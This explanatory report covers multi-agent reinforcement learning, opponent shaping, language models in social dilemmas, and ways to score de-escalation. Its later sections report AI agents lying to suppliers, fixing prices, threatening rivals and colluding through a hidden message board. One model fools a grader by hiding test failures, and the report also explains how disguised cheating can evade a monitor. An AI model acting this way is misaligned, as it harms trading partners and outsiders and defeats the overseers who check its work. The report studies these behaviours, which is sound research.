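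The agent also has to stick to the rule when it is about to crash, even though swerving would always be better at that point. Training could help by making the refusal a habit instead of a decision it makes in the moment. But if an opponent with access to the model finds that it always swerves in the end, the rule won't deter anyone.

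## What has multi-agent reinforcement learning shown?

Training can make an agent habitually stand firm or back down, but only if the agent is rewarded for it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from reward at once, so each one's best behaviour depends on what the others learn. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to study whether agents that each pursue their own reward learn to cooperate, and with the simplest methods, the agents usually learn to defect.

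### Why separate learners end up defecting

In a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a higher reward no matter how often the opponent cooperates, so each training step makes a learner a little more likely to defect. If both players learn this way, both end up defecting.

Each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. It learns which actions earn the most reward against the opponent's current behaviour and ignores how its own moves will change that behaviour. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, but the agents still have to discover it. Untrained agents move more or less at random, so they don't reliably punish defection, and both usually learn that defection earns more reward before either learns to retaliate.

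Exceptions include the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which learned separately and still kept prices high. In 2023, Bertrand and colleagues showed that simple learners can learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if their initial estimates of the reward from every choice are too high.

### Fighting over apples

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single move, but on a shared server an agent has to learn to cooperate and keep doing so over many steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built games of this second kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In a sequential social dilemma, the long-run payoffs from peaceful and aggressive behaviour rank in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game, but agents act over many steps.

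In the Gathering game, two agents on a grid earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick up, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, agents didn't learn to attack, because neither could collect apples fast enough to cause a shortage. When the rate of firing changed during training, it almost always rose.

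Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive. Caring about the future supports cooperation in the simple repeated game, but in Gathering an attack takes time now and brings its benefit later, while the rival is away.

Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Hunting together was the harder skill to learn, and larger networks made the wolves more cooperative. These networks were tiny by today's standards, but the result suggests that greater ability helps most with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In a dispute between coding agents, the harder behaviour could be either sabotage or negotiation.

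### Shaping the opponent's next step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that trains each agent to improve its payoff against the opponent as it will be after the opponent's next learning step. The agent therefore learns to influence how its opponent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how agents 1 and 2 behave, and V₁ and V₂ the total payoffs they can expect. In each training step, LOLA changes θ₁ by:

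δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

An ordinary, or "naive", learner uses only the part before the plus sign. The pieces are:

- ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is how much agent 1 gains at once by changing its own behaviour.
- ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 would gain if agent 2 changed.
- ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how far a change by agent 1 alters agent 2's incentive to change.
- δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps.

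The formula comes from estimating V₁ after agent 2 has changed θ₂ by η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, the step a naive learner would take. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and a matrix.

A small example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose B cooperates with probability *c* in every round. A copies B's last move with probability *r* and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, A averages 1 + 4*c* − *rc* − *rc*² per round and B averages 1 + 4*rc* − *c* − *rc*². Both *r* and *c* start at one half.

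Copying B more often makes A cooperate more often, which lowers A's payoff at a rate of 0.75, so a naive learner would copy less. But A's payoff rises at a rate of 3 as B becomes more cooperative, and B's incentive to cooperate rises at a rate of 3 as A copies more. LOLA multiplies these two rates together and by η to get 9η, which outweighs the 0.75 if η is more than about 0.08. A then learns to copy B, and B learns that cooperating raises its payoff.

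If A cooperated at a fixed rate whatever B did, LOLA's extra term would push A to cooperate less. Raising that rate would give B more reason to defect, because defecting earns B 2 more than cooperating when A cooperates, but only 1 more when A defects.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing Tit for Tat. A further experiment compared what an agent gets by using each method:

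| Agent's method | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent scores higher with LOLA against either opponent, so self-interested developers would have reason to adopt it. A more elaborate agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA scored only −1.17 against a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary searching more widely for weaknesses in LOLA might still find some.

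### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, or at least an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimates, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% for agents that ignore colour.

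LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when both sides use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. COLA is designed to remove this inconsistency, and another variant, Stable Opponent Shaping, mixes LOLA with a more stable learning rule. *LOQA* (2024) avoids simulating the opponent's learning. It assumes that the opponent tends to choose actions with high expected payoffs, and trains the agent to influence those payoffs.

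Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Training normally makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage with:

own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (opponent's advantage now)

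Here β sets the strength of the effect, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Recent rounds count for more in the sum.

Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an agent could share something that would leave it 1 point worse off and its opponent 3 points better off. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, sharing scores −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training encourages it. If they add up to −2, sharing scores −4, so training discourages it. The agent learns to share when it has done well so far and to withhold help when it hasn't. Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA, and LOLA under some conditions, contain versions of the same calculation.

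They also tried Advantage Alignment in a larger game, where seven agents pick apples from six bushes. An apple doesn't grow back if there are no others near it, so picking a bush bare kills it. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. A best-of-ten score shows that the method can do this well, but not how reliably it does.

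Newer methods need less information about the opponent. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce the learning rule. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's payoff table and what the agent observes during play. It came first on average in a tournament of five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. However, when two copies played each other during training, the researchers credited each with the pair's average payoff, which directly rewarded the rule for cooperating with itself.

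### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with more cooperative habits than small networks because they have learned from human writing and from training on how to behave. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether these habits survive reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three two-player games, rewarding each agent for its own payoff, and all the models became greedy in every game.

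In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange a message, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, each player receives coins in proportion to their claim.

Both players average 50 per round over time if they leave all the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if they both always claim everything. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that honestly reported their hands and then claimed all the coins.

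Rewarding agents for the two players' combined payoff made them cooperative but easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment were much harder to exploit. These are average scores per round for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, over eight training runs:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
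| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the possible gains in return for protection against greedy opponents. They also took advantage of partners that never retaliated.

Piche and colleagues then trained an opponent to beat a fixed agent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the opponent began to outscore it after about 50 training steps. The opponent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the opponent learned to cooperate. This is encouraging evidence that training can produce an agent that resists exploitation even by an opponent trained to beat it, though an opponent using a different method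 might still find a weakness.

The training wasn't reliable. Two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. The method also needs the other agents' rewards during training, which a company wouldn't normally have for a competitor's agent.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) showed that one language model can steer another's learning through play alone, leading it either to cooperate or to act in ways the first can exploit.

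### Cooperation from varied partners

A simpler approach is to vary the partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas without any shaping method. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had, and they ended up cooperating with one another.

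The researchers traced how this happened:

1. Varied partners taught the agents to adapt during a game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. Its partner can cooperate just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile, while keeping the larger share. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to do this.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated.

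Without the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start which partner they faced. An agent that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to learn to adapt, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it.

Language models already adapt to what they read during a conversation, so Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to them. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of variety among training partners matters. When they removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept training their model against its older versions, it still became greedy. Older versions of one greedy learner may be too similar to teach it much. Another risk is that a developer who stopped training at the extortion stage would have an agent that is good at exploiting its partners.

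### When both sides are fair

Many real disputes have several ways to cooperate, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way. Suppose two firms' agents can follow plan X, which gives one firm 10 and the other 3, or plan Y, which gives each firm 5. If the agents choose different plans, both firms get nothing. An agent trained to maximize the total will choose X, while one trained to help whichever side is worse off will choose Y. If each firm uses a different one of these rules, both will get nothing, even though both rules are impartial.

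In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play each other. The agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In two games where different rules of fairness favor different outcomes, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different rules. Some agents also treated the other's use of a different rule as defection and punished it.

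Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive policies, which can follow more than one rule of fairness. Each agent has a list of rules it accepts and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behavior that no rule on its list would explain. In the simpler of the two games, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

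Flexible agents are easier to exploit. Suppose one firm would get 10 under plan X and 5 under plan Y. If its agent accepts both plans and the other firm's agent accepts only Y, they will always end up with Y. The flexible agent still does better with 5 than with nothing. But firms that expect flexible opponents have a reason to give their own agents short lists of acceptable plans, and two short lists may not overlap. The researchers wrote the lists by hand and let the agents know each other's payoffs, whereas a company negotiating with a stranger would have to guess the stranger's list and payoffs.

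### Changing the game with contracts

Developers can also leave the learning method alone and change the payoffs. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt and colleagues let agents agree to binding transfers of reward before they play. For example, two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that anyone who defects pays the other 3:

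| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so even two naive learners should learn to cooperate. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1.

Haupt and colleagues proved more generally that if agents can observe everything that matters in the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats produces the highest possible total payoff. They also tested contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

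The method requires somebody to detect defections and collect the payments. An operating system might do this for agents on one server, but two rival companies would need a marketplace or a court that both accept. Contracts are also written to benefit only the parties who sign them. Two sellers could use one to enforce a cartel, for example, by agreeing that whoever cut its price would pay the other.

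### Rewarding agents for beating others

Some training rewards make conflict more attractive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Clifton compares how training could produce spite to evolutionary pressures that may favour it in nature.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. An agent rewarded for its own payoff has no reason to do this. If it is rewarded for its lead over the rival instead, it gains 2. Rewarding the lead also removes the usual reason to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave the agents tied, so neither loses any reward if cooperation breaks down.

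The pressure is weaker in a large group. If an agent's reward is its lead over the average of nine rivals, making one of them lose 3 points lowers that average by only a third of a point, while the agent loses 1 point.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a tournament design that avoids the problem by splitting entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it cannot improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score. However, the organizers learn less about each agent because it plays against only some of the others.

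Many training methods for language models compare an agent's attempts with each other, which doesn't reward spite in this way. Zero-sum games do reward an agent for its opponent's losses, since one side can gain only what the other loses. Researchers already train language models on such games, and *GameSmith* (2026) generates new ones. A model could learn useful strategic skills from them, but developers should check whether it also starts treating ordinary negotiations as contests to win.

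Reducing spite might make an agent easier to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a real risk but doubts that it outweighs the benefit. Opponents would have to notice that the agent had become less spiteful before they could exploit it.

### From small games to deployed agents

Most of these results come from two-player games with a few possible moves and exact scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five numbers fully describe a LOLA agent's behaviour, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An agent on a shared server, however, has to work out which actions count as cooperation before it can choose to cooperate.

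Another limitation is that Piche and colleagues always paired agents from the same training run, so the 41.6 for Advantage Alignment measures only how well those agents do with each other. Agents from two separate runs might do worse together, as Stastny and colleagues' agents did when there was more than one fair outcome.

Opponent shaping works best on opponents that are still learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* distinguishes these from agents whose training ends before deployment. A deployed language model may be fixed in this sense, though it can still adapt within a conversation. The habits an agent learned through shaping can still help it against a fixed opponent, as the scores against greedy agents show, but the agent may be unable to improve that opponent's behaviour.

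The largest gap in this research concerns conflicts already under way. The experiments mostly measured whether agents reached cooperation from a fresh start, and Tit for Tat is good at that because it begins by cooperating. But the LOLA agents that learned it also learned to defect after a round in which both had defected, so two of them that started in mutual defection would keep defecting.

A few examples suggest that agents can recover from conflict. In a sample negotiation game from Duque and colleagues, two Advantage Alignment agents began greedily and gradually became cooperative. In one of Piche and colleagues' games, a language model answered a greedy claim with one of its own, then went back to cooperating after its partner did. But it waited for its partner to cooperate first, and two agents that both wait will keep fighting. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for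 Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier studies in which both people and language models had difficulty restoring trust after a betrayal. Developers could start some training games with several rounds of mutual attacks already played, so that agents earn more reward if they find a way out of the conflict.

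## What happens when developers train language models for or against conflict?

Outsiders can rarely link a commercial language model's behaviour in a conflict to a particular part of its training. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, is a partial exception because Anthropic explained one thing it had left out of the model's training.

### The training Anthropic removed

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. In the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, the company reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so it removed the training. This could happen because training that rewards an agent for getting a lower price rewards an invented quote from a rival supplier as much as honest haggling.

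Andon Labs ran both models through its simulated year of selling snacks. It had caught Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models in deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, such as lying about refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found none of this in Opus 4.8, but the new model was much worse at business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. These are the final balances in the solo test:

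| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to scams and weak negotiating, but Opus 4.8 had other problems. It often left its machine mostly empty, and when competing with other models it kept the price of a Coke well above theirs even after sales stopped. Andon Labs suspects that it was also forgetting things. At the maximum setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often. The earnings gap at the high setting is probably a better guide to how much the removed training had raised earnings, although it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models.

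According to the system card, Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier misbehaviour. But Andon Labs itself reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals who abandoned the agreed price, warning that one "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom".

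When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, the reason seemed to be the risk of getting caught. It called one proposal "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model's written reasons aren't always its real ones, but if these were, Opus 4.8 might collude more in a market where it expected no punishment.

The improvement didn't last in later models. Twelve days after its report on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs described how Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival seller dependent on it for stock. Fable 5 still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, so dishonesty doesn't guarantee good results even in a test that rewards only profit. Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic, and it earned slightly more than Opus 4.7. These results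 don't show whether Anthropic had restored the training it removed.

### Training one agent to persuade the others

In a controlled experiment reported in *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to argue for cooperation and then placed it among agents without that training.

They used the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team argue in turn and then vote to cooperate or defect. Each team gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The payoffs are three times as large in round 5, five times in round 8 and ten times in round 10, which makes late betrayal tempting.

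The training examples came from Kimi-K2, a larger model that was already good at the game. The researchers simulated 10,000 games against nine kinds of opponent and instructed Kimi-K2 to make principled and persuasive arguments. They kept only examples in which an agent chose to cooperate and justified it by the common good, whatever the opponent had done, and discarded any in which the agent reasoned about retaliation. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples.

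In a second version of the test, the trained agents could announce how they would vote but couldn't give reasons. The table shows how often teams cooperated:

| Trained agents in a team of five | Free to argue | Announcing votes only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | not applicable |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that the trained agents' arguments caused most of the effect. Teammates of a single trained agent switched their votes towards cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times, which supports this conclusion. The last two rows are puzzling, however, because three trained agents are a majority and could have won every vote alone. Perhaps they voted differently when they couldn't argue, in which case the test measures more than their effect on teammates.

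One trained agent also increased cooperation among other companies' models, from about 65% to 92% in teams of LLaMA agents and from about 41% to 66% in teams of Mistral agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not fine-tuned for this, was a better persuader than the trained agent when the researchers prompted it to promote cooperation, but a worse one when they didn't.

The training could make a team easy to exploit, because the researchers removed examples of retaliation, which is what protects strategies like Tit for Tat. Counting the three rounds with larger payoffs, a team that always cooperates against one that always defects loses 150 points over the game, and its opponent gains 150. If both teams always defected, each would lose 75. An agent that is good at persuading its colleagues might also use the same arguments for the common good to recruit sellers into a cartel.

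Hsing and colleagues then tried the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents gather and trade sugar and spice, and starve if they run out of either. After two agents agree on a trade, each can still break its promise. The researchers instructed every agent to be an exploiter. When all 100 agents were copies of the trained model, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% for the original model. Of the trained agents, 85% died of old age instead of starving, compared with 13% of agents using the original model.

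The trained agents therefore still cooperated in a very different task, even against instructions. A principal who wanted an agent to bargain hard might consider this a fault. Because the trained agents dealt only with one another, we can't conclude from this result that a few of them would improve a population of unfamiliar agents, or that they would survive among real exploiters.

This experiment comes the closest of those described here to training agents to leave a conflict, since the examples included cooperating again after an opponent's betrayal. But the cooperation rate counts every round equally, so a team that never started fighting could get the same score as one that fought and then made peace.

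### Lessons that made agents more hostile

Conflict can also teach an agent to expect the worst. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a series of increasingly complex games, hoping to teach them to cooperate. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' instructions for the next game. The experiment tested these written lessons without changing the models' weights, so fine-tuning might work differently.

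The final game lasted ten rounds. In each round, every player decided how many tokens to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the four. Players could then punish one another, at a cost of 1 token to the punisher and 3 to the target. The average payoffs in this game were:

| Preparation | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One short game with a shared pot | 199.0 |
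| Three games in random order | 182.0 |
| Three games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| Three games in the planned order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full course reduced payoffs by 27.4%. It began with three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which players have little future cooperation to protect, and the lessons taught players that cooperation fails. Players then applied this to a longer game in which cooperation could have raised their payoffs. One concluded that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy".

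Players expected betrayal in 62% of the reasoning records when they had the strategic lessons, but in under 5% when they had neutral ones, such as advice to consider the options carefully. This shows that the games themselves didn't cause the expectation. Neither group cooperated at all by the researchers' measure, so the difference in payoffs may come from how much players punished each other, since every token spent on punishment destroys four in total.

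If a developer trained agents on hundreds of destructive fights and most of them ended in betrayal, the agents might learn to strike first. The training would also need to include disputes that end well and rivals who turn out to have meant no harm.

Letting models send each other a single word sometimes worked better than the lessons. In a Stag Hunt, a game where cooperating brings a high reward only if enough others also cooperate, groups of four different models never cooperated when they couldn't send messages. When each could send one word beforehand, they cooperated 48.3% of the time.

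In the game with the shared pot, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that promised to cooperate became targets. When the researchers multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. Much of the difference comes from how much players get back from their own contributions. With four players sharing the pot and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back only 0.4 of each token it puts in. At 4, it gets the whole token back, so it loses nothing by contributing and has little reason to break its promise.

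### Each kind of training has its own hazard

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, Anderson argues that developers who train agents together can make them too hostile or too compliant, depending on what they reward. Several cases worry Anderson, including Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.7.

In fully cooperative training, all the agents work towards one goal. AI companies already train models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. Anderson's main example of the danger of such training is an incident during a cybersecurity test, when OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes subagent training was an important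 reason its agents deferred to others. The evidence is still incomplete, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test. But an agent that gives up its own task whenever a group asks could avoid fighting other agents and still collude with them.

Developers might instead reward each agent for its share of a group's success. Agents then have reason to exaggerate what they did, let others do the hard parts, or hide their work so that nobody else can take credit. Competitive training, in which agents try to make money at one another's expense, encourages threats and exploitation. Anderson adds that agents trained to resist manipulation by rivals may become more attached to their current goal and harder for people to correct.

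Anderson doubts that having another model watch for bad behaviour and penalize it will work as long as the behaviour still brings a high reward. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for cheating a supplier, minus 15 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 80% of cheating, the agent loses 2 points on average each time it cheats, so training discourages cheating. But if the agent finds a disguise that reduces detection to 40%, it gains 4 points on average, and training encourages disguised cheating.

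Anderson argues this but reports no experiment on it. Models can, however, work out how to fool a grader. The system card for Opus 4.8 describes a case from internal use where a grader read the end of the agent's record and sent the agent back to work if tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 found the grader's script and decided the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare, and the case doesn't show that penalties had taught the model to do this.

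Andon Labs' observations of Fable 5 also fit Anderson's concern. The model lied to suppliers and joined cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. Removing the training that rewards misbehaviour, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, avoids teaching concealment in this way but may also remove useful skills.

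### What caused the changes?

Anthropic tracks how different training environments affect its models, so it may have good evidence that the removed training caused the dishonesty. Comparing the finished models can't confirm this, because they differ in other ways. Opus 4.8 also scored better than Opus 4.7 on honesty in tests unrelated to business.

Anthropic also removed business training and practice against adversarial agents at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The business training may have taught Opus 4.7 to lie, and the adversarial practice may have taught it to spot scams. In that case, Anthropic could have dropped the first and kept the second. Or both skills may have come from learning to treat other agents as opponents to outwit, and then Anthropic would have needed another way to teach caution.

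Some evidence suggests that agents can resist exploitation without becoming aggressive. In small games, agents trained with opponent shaping cooperated with one another and were hard to exploit. Claude Opus 5.5 also made a profit without joining any cartel, though it lied to suppliers. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model honest, but we can't tell from Opus 5.5's results alone whether such training caused them.

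Anthropic's largest published team of agents provides little evidence about training for or against conflict. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a common goal, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues gave them no structure beyond a hierarchy, telling the lead agent to divide up the work and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. In an earlier project, agents had lost track of what the others were doing and stopped coordinating well. The researchers solved that by building a platform that showed which pieces of the proof were ready to work on, rather than by training the agents to settle disputes.

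Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, likewise lists subagents and code ownership among its topics but not disputes between agents. Anthropic observed in August that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with peers that have their own goals when there is no clear hierarchy. Teams with a clear chain of command avoid this difficulty.

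The Red-Black experiment gives the firmest evidence that training can make agents more cooperative, because its teams differed mainly in how many fine-tuned agents they contained. The neutral lessons in Madmoun and Lahlou's study are almost as useful, since they separate the effect of reading about a conflict from the effect of playing it. Neither experiment, nor Anthropic's change to Opus 4.8, compared two copies of a model after training only one to leave fights that had already begun. A developer could run that comparison while giving both copies the same business training, which would show whether an agent can learn to stop fighting without learning to trust a swindler.

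## How can de-escalation be tested?

To test whether training has taught an agent to leave conflicts, a developer needs to score how its conflicts end. The simplest score is the truce rate, the share of conflicts in which all sides agree to stop. Mythos 5's truce rate on the shared server was 98%. But an agent can also raise its truce rate by giving up its principal's task, colluding with its rival, or making peace only after it has won.

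### What a truce can hide

If all three agents on the server agree that two should drop out, their users may end up with the same result as if those two had given up. In one of the performance contests Anthropic observed between Mythos 5 agents, the agent installing Rust won after looking for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. It had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

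The truce rate also doesn't measure how quickly agents make peace. A run in which one agent locks out its rivals for an hour and then relents counts the same as one in which they talk after five minutes. Two sellers who end a price war by agreeing on a price floor would get a perfect score, even though they are colluding.

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) measured agreement and results separately. Teams of agents had to divide up goals without talking, and they clashed 8,511 times, nearly always over who should pursue which goal. With all seven models, teams finished sooner when the language model settled these clashes than when a fixed rule did. But teams using either of two Llama models still took longer than teams using a simple greedy method without a language model. Finishing time depended on how often agents agreed, how good their agreements were and how often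 they clashed.

### Six measures

A fuller set of measures would catch the failures that a truce rate hides:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Damage before settlement | Work, money and computing time that all sides lost | Peace after a lockout |
| Time to settlement | Time from the first hostile move to the last | Slow recognition of a spiral |
| Survival of the principal's task | What the principal got, compared with a fair settlement | Surrender |
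| Loss to a deliberate exploiter | Shortfall from the best possible score against that opponent | Giving in to threats |
| Harm to outsiders | Change in what customers or other users get | Collusion |
| Wrong exits | Share of worthwhile contests that the agent left | Excessive caution |

Developers need to be careful about how they count runs that never settle, because the choice can greatly change the average time to settle. Suppose an agent settles half its fights in 30 minutes and is still fighting in the other half when the test stops after four hours. The average is 30 minutes if the developer counts only the settled fights, but 2 hours and 15 minutes if the others count as four hours each.

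A test can detect wrong exits only if it includes contests that the agent should continue. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test with a similar problem, in which a single agent investigates a failing computing job and the right decision is always to take no action. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic explains that Opus 4.7 was more hesitant, not more thorough. A test containing only destructive fights would reward timidity in the same way.

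### Three agents and three opponents

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, so that unbroken peace is worth 30 to each side and unbroken fighting 10. It could meet three kinds of opponent:

- A peaceful opponent plays Tit for Tat.
- A mistaken opponent does the same, except that it attacks in the first round because it wrongly thinks that the agent has attacked it.
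- An exploiting opponent attacks in every round.

One agent always yields, so it cooperates whatever happens. Another never yields and attacks in every round. A third yields conditionally. It cooperates until the opponent attacks, strikes back once, and then holds back for two rounds. If the opponent is still attacking in the second of those rounds, the agent fights to the end. These are their scores:

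| Agent | Peaceful opponent | Mistaken opponent | Exploiting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Never yields | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Yields conditionally | 30 | 26 | 7 |

Against the mistaken opponent, the conditional agent does slightly worse than the one that always yields, because striking back provokes one more attack. Against the exploiter, it scores 7 out of a possible 10, because it cooperates for three rounds.

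The best agent depends on how common each kind of opponent is:

| Peaceful, mistaken and exploiting opponents | Always yields | Never yields | Yields conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | **28.5** | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 22.8 | 11.6 | **23.8** |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 2.9 | **10.2** | 9.1 |

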